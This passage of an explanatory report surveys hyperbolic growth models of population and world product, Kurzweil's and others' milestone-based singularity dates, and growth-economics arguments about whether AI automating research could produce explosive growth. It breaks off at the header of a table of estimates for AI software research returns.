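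The paper's proposal seems serious, whatever one thinks of its date. Von Foerster and colleagues called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. They estimated that this would require halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. Cohen criticized von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing smaller families, but this is true only of the equation, since the paper itself called for smaller families. The birth rate has since fallen to roughly half its 1960 level, as Shendruk notes, which is about the reduction proposed in the paper.

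### Kremer's economics of population and ideas

Von Foerster and his co-authors used an analogy with games to explain why growth should rise with population. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He starts from the fact that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. Inventing a better plough takes the same work whether a thousand farmers use it or a million, so a larger population gets more out of each invention and also has more potential inventors.

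In Kremer's model, output is *A* × *p*^α, where *A* is the level of technology and *p* is population. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less output than the last, and α is below 1. Population grows until output per head falls to subsistence, which makes population proportional to *A*^(1/(1−α)). If landowners' share of output, 1 − α, is about a third, population rises with the cube of technology, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. Technology grows at a rate *gp*, where *g* is each person's research productivity. Population therefore grows at the rate *gp*/(1 − α), which is the equation derived above, with *a* equal to *g*/(1 − α).

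Population growth keeps accelerating even if new ideas become harder to find as technology advances, as long as every improvement goes on producing more people. Kremer considered this case, which the economist Charles Jones had raised. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, and land's share is a third, the growth rate of population rises with the two-thirds power of population instead of in direct proportion to it. The curve still reaches infinity, but later.

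The model does not imply that populous countries should be richer or more inventive, because ideas cross borders. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but could draw on the inventions of at least as many people. A fair comparison is possible only between places that cannot learn from one another. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age created a few such places by cutting off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from each other. Kremer found that the societies with larger initial populations later had faster growth in both technology and population. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on a curve fitted to world totals. However, there were only a handful of these societies, and they differed in many ways besides size.

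Kremer also tested the curve on population estimates going back a million years, whereas von Foerster had used estimates going back two thousand. The growth rate rose roughly in line with population for most of that time, then levelled off in the twentieth century. It averaged 0.0003% a year among the earliest humans, 0.07% in the fourth millennium BCE, 0.6% in the first half of the nineteenth century and 2% in the 1960s.

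### Roodman's curve for world product

World product did not obviously depart from the accelerating curve when population did. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written for Open Philanthropy, Roodman therefore fitted the curve to output. He considered output a better measure of a society's capacity to innovate than population was, and he began in 10,000 BCE because earlier figures are so conjectural.

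In the formula for hyperbolic growth, the growth rate is *s* × *y*^*B*, where *y* is the size of the economy and *s* is a constant. Von Foerster's and Kremer's simple curves have a *B* of about 1. Roodman estimates *B* at about 0.55 for world product since 10,000 BCE, which means each doubling of the economy has raised its growth rate by about 46%. On suitably stretched axes, the data lie close to a straight line, and the rises of farming and industry look like small deviations from it. Extended forward, the line reaches $500 trillion in 2037, more than $30 quadrillion at the start of 2046 and infinity in 2047.

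A smooth curve leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Roodman added them with stochastic calculus, which describes quantities subject to constant random shocks. In his model a shock has lasting effects, because a smaller economy innovates more slowly. He then simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE. In a sample of twenty, one economy exploded by 3000 BCE, while others had not exploded by 5000 CE. Across 10,000 simulations, the median year of explosion was 1527, and actual world product stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles.

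Starting from the world product of 2019, Roodman's model puts the median date of the explosion at 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance of never having one at 1 in 10^69. Roodman had hoped that including randomness would make infinite output merely possible. These odds assume that the model's equation will continue to hold, which is the point in dispute.

Roodman tested that assumption by fitting the model to the data up to a given date and checking where the next figure fell among the model's forecasts. When he used data up to 1700, world product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th in their tests. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random, so three very high ones in a row suggest that the nineteenth century was a break with the past, as Hanson's modes imply. The four results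 since 1990 were all low because growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

On a hyperbola, the time left until infinity is 1 divided by the product of *B* and the current growth rate. With a *B* of 0.55, an economy 28 years from infinity in 2019 should have been growing by about 6.5% a year. World product had grown by about 3.7% a year since 2000. As with population in 1987, the level was near the curve, but the growth rate was well below it.

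Roodman also asked whether standard economics could produce such a curve. Robert Solow's growth model, which economists still teach, has labour, capital, skills and technology as inputs. It assumes that technology improves at a constant rate set outside the model, which keeps growth steady. Roodman instead let the economy invest in technology as it does in the other inputs, and illustrated the result with an economy that starts with one unit of each input and one unit of output. If labour, capital and skills double in a generation, output doubles, and if technology also doubles, output doubles again, to 4. The next generation can therefore invest four times as much, which triples each input from 2 to 6 and raises output ninefold, to 36.

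Economies of this kind never stabilize, and they either explode or decay depending on the assumptions. In one of Roodman's simulations, growth depletes natural resources, and world product soars and then collapses. He does not expect output to become infinite, because inventions take time to spread and a process of finite steps produces only very large numbers. He takes the predicted infinity as a sign that some neglected factor is about to matter and that the long-run path is unstable, with collapse possible as well as explosion.

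### Why the curve broke

For population, the neglected factor was family size. Kremer's simple model assumes that population immediately reaches the number that technology can support, but real populations can grow by only a few percent a year. When technology improves faster than that, output grows faster than population and the average person becomes richer. Above a certain income, people have fewer children as they grow richer still, a fall in birth rates that demographers call the demographic transition. Kremer shows that it follows from the acceleration itself, since faster progress raises incomes enough to slow population growth.

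World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. The curve could not have lasted much longer in any case. Growth of 9% a year, which the formula required in 2016, would take more than 90 births a year for every 1,000 people, nearly twice the rate in the countries where women have the most children.

The blogger Scott Alexander applied this to the singularity in his essay *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*, also released as a recording by the SSC Podcast (2019). He credits most of its good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. On Alexander's account, history ran on a loop in which more people had more ideas, ideas created wealth, and wealth supported more people. This loop was heading for a singularity in the twenty-first century until the demographic transition broke the link between wealth and population, so that growth could no longer reinforce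 itself. Alexander thought that AI could restore the loop if machines replaced people as the source of ideas.

According to Jones's research equation, as Kremer presents it, if ideas become harder to find, technology can keep growing at a constant rate only while the number of people looking for them grows too. In the case where each invention adds a fixed amount, technology eventually grows as fast as population, so it grows 2% a year when population grows by 2% and stops growing when population is constant. On that reasoning, if the singularity is cancelled because population levels off, growth eventually stagnates rather than returning to a steady rate. Population may also fall. *Long-term population projections* (2024) shows that if women have on average 1.66 children, as they did in the United States in 2020, world population would fall so far after 2100 that today's numbers would look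 like a brief spike.

"Cancelled" may still be too strong a word. The loop depends on how many people produce ideas, and that number can rise for decades in a stable population as more countries grow rich enough to train researchers. Growth in world product has also slowed much less than population growth, although Roodman attributes part of the recent growth in product to poor countries catching up, which cannot continue indefinitely. Earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and he does not think anyone can be sure this one is different.

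### Was there ever a steady acceleration?

Alexander's argument assumes that growth really did follow the curve until it broke. Ben Garfinkel disputes this in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, which tests the claim that the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the economy until the twentieth century. He objects that Kremer's main statistical result shows only that the growth rate has risen. Growth is undisputedly much faster now than in the Stone Age, but one or two sudden jumps could explain that without any general tendency to accelerate in between. Garfinkel also cites radiocarbon dating that suggests farming brought distinct bursts of growth in different regions. He thinks it most likely that growth in each era was irregular and stayed under a rough ceiling, which farming and then industry raised.

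Kremer's own figures give Garfinkel a good deal of support. Between 1000 BCE and the year 1, population rose from 50 million to 170 million, or by about 0.12% a year. Over the next fourteen centuries it grew by only 0.05% a year, to 350 million. If the growth rate were proportional to population, it should have more than doubled between the two periods, but it more than halved. The Mongol invasions and the Black Death explain part of the shortfall, but growth was also close to zero between 200 and 400.

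Later studies find no single curve either. *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025), which uses data from 10,000 BCE to 2023, finds that population at first grew exponentially, doubling about every 2,000 years, and that growth then gradually sped up. Population followed a hyperbola only from about 1700. That curve pointed to a singularity in 2030, but growth departed from it this century. *Global population* (2024) also reports that growth was irregular, and that its pattern changed when farming began and when the Roman Empire fell.

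The estimates may not be good enough to settle the question. According to *Ecological science and tomorrow's world* (2010), population grew faster in the first 5,000 years of farming than in the second, because denser settlements could sustain diseases such as measles. Kremer's table instead shows growth speeding up between those periods. The main series are also not independent, as What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) shows. Maddison relied heavily on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 population atlas for all dates before 1500, and De Long took his early population figures from Kremer, who had used the same atlas. An error in the atlas could therefore reappear in Kremer's, Hanson's and Roodman's results.

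Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. Rejecting a *B* of 1 rules out only one speed of acceleration, but any *B* above zero leads to infinity, including Roodman's own estimate of 0.55. He also complained that few people in the debate say what would count as a bad fit, since any curve matches the data if one treats every discrepancy as error. A model has to specify how the errors should behave, for instance that a miss in one century should not predict a miss in the next. Kremer had checked this, so Roodman thought Garfinkel had dismissed Kremer's results too quickly. He conceded that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may be no better than argument in words.

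Roodman and Hanson are closer on the main question than this exchange suggests. Roodman finds it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, since his own model could not account for the nineteenth century, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that the episodes are over. But he thinks the idea lacks a simple theory that would generate them. He also doubts that episodes make a singularity less likely, because if Hanson is right that the next growth mode could double the economy every few weeks, the same logic implies that another mode would soon follow, with a doubling time of seconds.

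Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, likewise holds that growth could accelerate again whether it follows one curve or moves in jumps. If it follows one curve, it has fallen below that curve and might return to it. If it moves in jumps, long steady periods have ended in a jump before, so recent steady growth does not rule out another. The choice between the two readings matters much more for timing, because only the single curve yields a date such as 2047, and then only if something again turns extra output into extra ideas as reliably as population growth once did.

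## Kurzweil and the timelines of historical milestones

Most of the public learned of the singularity through Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who became a director of engineering at Google. Kurzweil started from the falling price of computing, whereas von Foerster had started from population and Roodman from world product. He concluded that AI would reach human level in 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045. To show that the acceleration is far older than computers, he also used lists of milestones, from the origin of life to the Internet, that occur at ever shorter intervals.

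### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that any evolutionary process, whether biological or technological, speeds up because each stage produces better methods, which help create the next stage sooner. Engineers, for example, use today's computers to design tomorrow's. Success also attracts money and effort, which speeds up progress further.

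In 2001 Kurzweil thought the overall rate of technical progress was doubling about every ten years. At that pace, a century would produce as much progress as about 14,800 years at the starting rate. He estimated 20,000 years for the twenty-first century because he expected the doubling time to shrink. These numbers are hard to check because he measures progress in "paradigm shifts", or fundamental changes of method, and there is no agreed way to count them.

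For computing, Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, covers only the last part of this period. Electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors came before chips. Each technology followed an S-curve, with a slow start, a rapid rise and a levelling off, and another took over before growth stopped. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to continue the trend.

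In the essay's simple model, computing power per dollar (*V*) is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers (*W*), and *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*, so both grow exponentially. Kurzweil then assumes that spending on computing also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate rise. In the curve he fitted to the data, the doubling time of computing power per dollar falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and eight months in 2045.

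The growth Kurzweil describes is faster than exponential, but he acknowledges that it stays finite and has no mathematical break. His singularity is a period when change becomes too fast for unaided humans to follow, so 2045 differs in kind from the dates at which von Foerster's and Roodman's formulas go to infinity.

Kurzweil extends the law to "all of technology", citing DNA sequencing, computer memory, communications, the number of Internet hosts and the shrinking size of devices. Nearly all of these are information technologies, where he says the law can be measured most precisely. Outside information technology, a projection of exponential progress from the 1969 Moon landing would have predicted large lunar bases long ago. Cheaper computing also does not automatically speed up the economy. World product took 19 years to double after 2000, while computing power per dollar should have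 doubled nearly 18 times on Kurzweil's curve.

### From cheap computing to 2029 and 2045

To predict a date for AI from the curve, Kurzweil estimated the computing power of a brain. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 20 million billion calculations a second. On his curve, $1,000 would buy that much around 2023. The curve is so steep that a hundredfold error in the estimate would move the date by only about six years.

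Kurzweil accepted that fast hardware would not be intelligent without the right software. He thought the most promising way to get that software was to scan the brain in detail and copy its design. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected effective models of the brain by the mid-2020s and machines that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation, by 2029. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that understanding of the brain was not growing exponentially, even if data about it might be. Today's language models did not come from brain scans but learned mainly from text, a route that Kurzweil mentions in his essay but ranks lower. His date could therefore turn out to be right even though he was wrong about the main route.

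Kurzweil thought that once machines reached human level, they would "necessarily soar past it", because they can copy skills from one another, think faster and remember everything. He imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times faster. A year would be like a millennium for them, and they would use that time to make themselves even more intelligent. This is Good's intelligence explosion, except that Kurzweil expected people to merge with the machines and take part in it.

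Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from a calculation in his 2005 book. He projected that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy as much computing power as all human brains combined. If the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on computing, it could buy a billion times that amount. Kurzweil considered this change profound enough to call the singularity. He chose the threshold, and the curve of projected computing power has no special feature there. If he had chosen a million times the power of all human brains, the date would have been about seven years earlier.

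### Kurzweil's position in 2026

The sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps both dates. In September 2026, the Hungarian site itmania.hu reported that Kurzweil still expected the first milestone around 2029 and the merger of human and artificial intelligence in less than two decades (*2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*). In June, *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* (Hopewell, 2026) reported his view that ageing could stop being a one-way process within about a decade.

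The size of the expected change has varied more than the date. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay hosted by the University of Southern California, quotes Kurzweil as saying that people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by 2045, while itmania.hu reported a million. At one doubling a year, that thousandfold difference equals ten years of progress, so the date does not seem to depend closely on the figure.

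Accounts of the earlier date differ too. According to *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (Orf, 2026), a Croatian reprint of a Popular Mechanics column, Kurzweil argued in 1999 that human-level AI would arrive when computers could perform a trillion operations a second, which he expected in 2029. That speed is hard to reconcile with his 2001 estimate for a single brain, which is 20,000 times as high.

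In October 2026, the economist John Quiggin reposted his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026). The subtitle jokingly compares superhuman AI to fusion power, as something 20 years away. The comparison does not really fit Kurzweil, whose singularity was 40 years away in 2005 and is 19 years away now. Quiggin's review identified the more important weakness, which is how much of Kurzweil's argument depends on Moore's law.

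### How shrinking gaps add up to a date

Kurzweil's milestone charts show how long ago each major event happened and how much time passed before the next one. One chart uses a list by Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster. The list begins with the formation of the Milky Way and the origin of life, continues through the first mammals, stone tools, farming and the printing press, and ends with the Internet. The gaps shrink from billions of years to a few decades. Farming and the industrial revolution are two of the list's 27 entries and have no more weight than the others. On this view, AI would be the latest step in a very long acceleration rather than a third turning point.

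Such a list can imply a date for the same reason that the shrinking doubling times of hyperbolic growth can. Suppose the first event happens in year 0, the next 800 years later, and each gap after that is half as long as the one before. The total of the gaps never exceeds 1,600 years, however many there are. More generally, if the first gap is *g* and each gap is the previous one divided by *α*, the limit is *g* × *α*/(*α* − 1).

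Shrinking gaps alone are not enough for a singularity, because gaps can shrink towards zero while their total grows without limit. This happens in the right-hand columns below, where the second gap is 800 years divided by two, the third is 800 divided by three, and so on.

| Gap | Each gap half the last | Ends in year | 800 divided by the gap's number | Ends in year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 800 years | 800 | 800 years | 800 |
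| 2nd | 400 years | 1200 | 400 years | 1200 |
| 3rd | 200 years | 1400 | 267 years | 1467 |
| 4th | 100 years | 1500 | 200 years | 1667 |
| 10th | 1.6 years | 1598 | 80 years | 2343 |
| 100th | almost nothing | 1600 | 8 years | 4150 |

The right-hand pattern is roughly what happens when the rate of events grows exponentially, as Kurzweil says it does. The left-hand pattern is hyperbolic, because each gap is a fixed share of the time left. Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run history at HSE University in Moscow, noticed that Kurzweil had described exponential growth but plotted a hyperbolic pattern. In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (Korotayev, 2025), a hyperbola accounts for 99.9% of the variation in Modis's series and an exponential for 28%.

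### The dates that Panov and Korotayev found

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov made a separate list of 19 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life four billion years ago to the information revolution of 1950. In *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, Panov (2005) found that each phase was shorter than the one before by a factor of about 2.67. The sequence converged on 2004, plus or minus 15 years, a range that ended in 2019.

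Panov called this pattern a description without a theory behind it, unfit for serious prediction of the far future. But he did extrapolate it backwards, and estimated that chemistry had taken five to seven billion years to produce life, longer than the Earth has existed. The evidence he cites suggests that this stage took less than 0.2 billion years on Earth. Panov proposed that the chemistry had begun on older planets and that its products reached Earth through space. A simpler explanation is that the pattern does not hold before the first event on the list.

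Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, analysed both lists the same way. He divided one year by each gap between events to get a rate, then looked for the final date that gave the best-fitting curve. For Modis's list the date was 2029, and the rate was close to 2 divided by the number of years left. That means one major change a century in 1829, with 200 years left, and one a millennium in the year 29, with 2,000 years left. Panov's list gave 2027, which is 23 years later than Panov's own result from essentially the same events.

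Korotayev doubted the whole exercise until he saw how well Modis's and Panov's lists of milestones agreed overall. Modis and Panov had worked without knowing of each other and shared no sources. Modis used English-language works by Western scientists, while most of Panov's sources were Russian. Few of their milestones between 400 million and 150,000 years ago match, and Modis has ten in that period while Panov has seven. Von Foerster's population curve, which ends in 2026, has nearly the same shape as the curves from the two lists. Korotayev concluded that a real regularity lay behind all three.

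Even so, Korotayev does not expect progress to become enormously faster around 2029. Population growth slowed decades before the final date of its own curve, and he thinks the evolution of technology and society is doing the same. He therefore reads the date as roughly the point where acceleration gives way to slowing. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* does not expect the hyperbola to continue either. The historian Akop Nazaretyan drew a more dramatic conclusion from much the same work. In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, he expects a decisive branching point for civilization near the middle of the century.

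The milestones cannot settle this disagreement. Modis's list ends in 1995 and Panov's essentially in 1950, so neither can show a slowdown after those dates. Korotayev's case depends on the comparison with population, but the lists identify nothing that would slow technological progress as the demographic transition slowed population growth.

### Memory and the choice of events

People remember recent events in finer detail than distant ones, and this alone could produce the curve. Suppose a writer in the year 2000 picks one important event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, each a tenth of the one before, and the series converges exactly on 2000. A writer who did the same in 1500 would find a singularity in 1500. Modis and Panov both made their lists around 2000, and every date fitted to those lists falls within 30 years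 of that time.

Modis raised this objection himself. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025), he quotes an earlier passage in which he recalls being told that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether people a thousand years from now would know what Facebook or the Internet was. If importance fades with time, he wrote, history will always seem to be approaching a singularity.

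Kurzweil replies that people are unlikely to forget events of the very highest importance. His forecasts also depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, too short a period for people to have forgotten much. This answers the worry about forgetting, but not the worry that people overrate what happened in their own lifetimes, a problem that relying on the last six milestones makes worse.

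The other common defence is that the lists come from other people, who were not trying to prove anything about acceleration. Modis's original list drew on 13 sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, a timeline from the American Museum of Natural History and a list by Paul Boyer, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. For the 2025 paper, Modis wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates, but only a few scientists contributed. He also used 25 milestones from ChatGPT. Borrowed lists protect against one author choosing events to fit a theory, but they do not remove the bias that compilers share because they all look back from the present.

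To combine the lists, Modis sorts 128 events into time intervals that grow longer the further back they lie, then takes the peaks as his final milestones. These peaks are bound to be further apart in the distant past, so the method contributes to the pattern. Panov admitted that there was no precise method for choosing the events, and thought that each date could safely move by up to 30% of its distance from the present.

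A different list of events can change the date. In *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022) considered only technology over the past 40,000 years, which they divided into four eras of six phases each, starting with hunting and gathering. Their series also fits a hyperbola closely, but the curve reaches its singularity in the early twenty-second century. They expect technological progress to speed up again after the 2030s, partly in response to an ageing population, and to slow down towards the end of the twenty-first century. Since Korotayev worked on both studies, the gap of about 80 years comes from the choice of events rather than a disagreement about method.

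### Modis's curve that levels off

Modis, whose list Kurzweil used, draws the opposite conclusion from it. He assumes that the greatest milestones are equally important, and defines importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one. A shorter gap therefore means that the milestone added more complexity. In 2002 he compared two curves for these additions, an exponential, which keeps rising, and the bell-shaped curve of logistic growth, in which the total follows an S-curve and the additions shrink after the midpoint.

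The exponential and logistic curves fit the data about equally well, except at the last point, where the exponential was too high. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) writes that the exponential predicted the next five milestones for 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. The logistic curve predicted the next two for 2033 and 2078. Modis saw nothing since the 1990s comparable to the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy, and concluded that the exponential had failed.

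This is a real test, because Modis had published the analysis some twenty years earlier, but he also decided what counted as a milestone. Someone else might have counted the smartphone or gene editing. The next result was less favourable to him, because in the 2025 paper he accepts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than his logistic curve predicted. The last four gaps between milestones on his lists are about 123, 50, 45 and 28 years, so they are still shrinking. After refitting the curve to milestones since the taming of fire, he still finds that complexity is at its peak, and now expects the next milestone between 2050 and 2052.

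Modis's forecast that the gaps between milestones will soon lengthen comes from his assumption of a logistic curve, since in modern times no gap on his list has yet been longer than the one before it. But a logistic curve looks almost exactly like an exponential until it nears its midpoint, so the long acceleration before 2000 isn't evidence against him. Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies level off in this way. He and Modis disagree about whether another technology will always take over when one does, which can't be settled from a list of past milestones.

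## Why AI that does research might speed up growth again

The forecasts of Hanson, Roodman and Kurzweil all extend past patterns. Growth economists have another argument for a third turning point. They start from how research produces new ideas and consider what would change if machines could do the research.

### The equation for new ideas

Most of this work uses an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

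dA/dt = δA^φL^λ

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well researchers can work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a year, but it is lower if some duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how existing technology affects the search for more. Better tools make discoveries easier, which raises φ, but people tend to make the easy discoveries first, which lowers it. φ is 1 in Kremer's main model and 0 in the variant where each invention adds a fixed amount to technology.

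Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology, δL^λ / A^(1−φ). When φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, because each 1% improvement takes more effort than the last. The growth rate then stays constant only if *A* doubles λ/(1−φ) times for each doubling of *L*, a ratio called the returns to research. With returns of 2, technology quadruples when research effort doubles, and with returns of 0.5 it rises by about 41%.

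Suppose that each improvement in technology also enlarges the research workforce, so that *L* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ+φ−1). If λ + φ is greater than 1, or equivalently if the returns to research exceed 1, the growth rate rises with *A* and growth is hyperbolic. At returns of exactly 1, growth is exponential, and below 1 it slows down. This is an exact version of the threshold that Yudkowsky compared to a nuclear chain reaction.

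When λ is 1, the returns determine whether growth speeds up or slows down. At returns of 1.5, φ is one third, and each doubling of technology raises the growth rate by 26%, so the next doubling takes about 79% as long. If the first takes a year, any number of doublings will take less than five years in total. At returns of 0.5, φ is −1, and each doubling halves the growth rate, so the next takes twice as long.

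| Doublings completed | Returns of 1.5 | Returns of 1 | Returns of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2 | 1.8 years | 2 years | 3 years |
| 5 | 3.3 years | 5 years | 31 years |
| 10 | 4.4 years | 10 years | 1,023 years |
| Infinitely many | 4.8 years | never | never |

The returns determine whether progress speeds up, but not how fast it starts or how far it goes. Even at returns of 0.5, two doublings in three years would be rapid progress. At returns of 1.5, technology would have to reach some limit, or the returns would have to fall, before the end of the fifth year.

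### Why people no longer meet the condition

For the American economy as a whole, the returns to research are well below 1. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts them at about 0.32, using estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, doubling research effort raises productivity by about 25%.

Returns that low might almost have been enough to accelerate growth in the farming era. In Kremer's model, population grows with the cube of technology, and research effort grows with population, so growth accelerates if the returns exceed one third. Nobody has measured the returns to research then, but the calculation shows how much the acceleration depended on better technology leading to more people.

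The demographic transition broke that link. Research effort kept growing, but only because countries educated more people and employed more of them in research. It grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015, according to figures from Bloom and colleagues used in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). Under Jones's equation, this rapid growth produces only steady technological progress, at a rate that settles at the returns to research multiplied by the growth rate of research effort, or about 1.4% a year.

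AI could restore the link between technology and research effort because a company with more revenue can buy more chips and run more copies of a program. Better software also adds to the workforce. If a new method halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, the same data centre can run twice as many. Research effort then grows in proportion to technology, provided that the AI can do the whole job.

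### The argument for the whole economy

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, examines whether world product could be growing by more than 30% a year by 2100, which Davidson calls explosive growth. At 30% a year, the world economy would double about every 2.6 years. The report gives three arguments that sufficiently advanced AI could bring about explosive growth.

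One of Davidson's arguments, which Alexander had also made, is that AI systems could restart the old loop by replacing people. Growth accelerated while the loop ran through people, so Davidson thinks it should be expected to accelerate again by default. Like Roodman's curve, this argument relies on poor data to show that growth accelerated as the theory predicts.

Another argument relies on growth models rather than ancient data. Economists designed many of these models to explain the steady growth of the past century, and most of those also predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers. In today's economy, each additional machine adds less output than the last because there are only so many people to operate them. If machines can also be the workers, output can be invested in more machines, which produce more output, without a shortage of labour slowing the process.

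Davidson's remaining argument is for people who distrust all such models. In Roodman's data, growth in world product first exceeded 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Davidson thinks 120 years of steady growth is too little evidence to rule out another tenfold rise. This argument gives a reason not to dismiss explosive growth, but no particular reason to expect it from AI.

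Erdil and Besiroglu work out the second argument in a model where output is A × K^β. *A* is technology, *K* is capital, including AI systems, and β measures how much output rises when capital increases. If investment in both capital and research doubles, capital eventually doubles, technology rises by a factor of 2^0.32, and output rises by a factor of 2^(0.32+β). Growth accelerates if output more than doubles, which requires β to be greater than 0.68.

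While people do most of the work, β is about 0.3, and output rises by only 54%. If machines could do all the work, a second set of machines could produce as much as the first. β would then be about 1, and output would rise to 2.5 times its earlier level. So returns of 0.32 are far too low for research to accelerate by itself, but could be enough for growth to accelerate if machines also did the producing. Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude in their review of economic models that fully automating production would greatly raise growth even without automated research, but that automating research alone might not.

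These results assume that machines can do essentially everything. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled what happens when they can't, treating AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation. As Erdil and Besiroglu summarize the model, automating research could raise the growth rate or even produce a singularity, but growth could also stay slow with almost everything automated, because the remaining tasks would become bottlenecks. If research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions and AI does 90% of them instantly, the same number of people can do at most ten times as much research.

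That is why Aghion, Jones and Jones emphasize full automation as the condition for explosive growth. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds a weaker condition for AI research. People can always have some tasks left, as long as the share of tasks they do keeps shrinking fast enough. The speed of automation then matters more than the date when machines take over the last task, and it is easier to measure.

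Erdil and Besiroglu have two other arguments for explosive growth. The first leaves out research and considers an economy that just keeps building AI workers. If it invests 20% of its output, it can grow by more than 30% a year as long as the hardware for one AI worker costs no more than about $15,000. They estimate that the hardware does cost $15,000, based on chip prices at the time and a rough estimate that the human brain performs a million billion operations a second, so there is no margin for error. The argument also requires software as efficient as the brain, though cheaper chips would make the cost condition easier to meet.

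Another argument is that automating a large share of jobs within a few years would raise output enough to push growth above 30%. This surge might end once the automation was complete, in which case it would be a large rise in the level of output rather than a turning point.

After considering nine objections, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth this century at about even. They take regulation especially seriously, but think blocking growth for long would require lasting cooperation between countries. Davidson was less confident. His tentative estimate, as Erdil and Besiroglu report it, was a 30% chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) reports that he also put the chance of human-level AI arriving early enough above 30%. Multiplying the two gives roughly one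 in ten or more. Davidson, who wrote before the release of ChatGPT, also considered stagnation highly plausible.

The growth rates in these models are much lower than Hanson's extrapolation suggests. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a model Hanson published in 2001, in which machine intelligence raises growth from 4.3% to about 40% a year. The economy would then double about every two years, compared with every two weeks in his extrapolation.

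### Estimates for AI software

An economy in which machines do all the work may be a long way off, but a feedback loop could begin earlier within AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that improved software can be used immediately to develop the next improvement, whereas better chips depend on factories that take years to build. Researchers call an acceleration that needs no additional chips a "software intelligence explosion". Whether one could happen depends on the returns to research in AI software, where *A* is the amount of useful work that software gets out of a given amount of computing.

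Nobody can observe the returns directly, but if software has improved at a steady rate, they equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of running AI models has recently risen about 2.5-fold a year and that staff numbers at leading laboratories have risen about 2.4-fold. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, so the returns are 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives returns of 1.

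Earlier estimates come from several kinds of software. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied chess programs in 2024. The research organization Forethought published two studies in 2025, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Tom Houlden. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives estimates for computer vision and language models. The table combines Tadepalli's collection of these results with the estimates by Bloom and by Cunningham.

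| Estimate | What it covers | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
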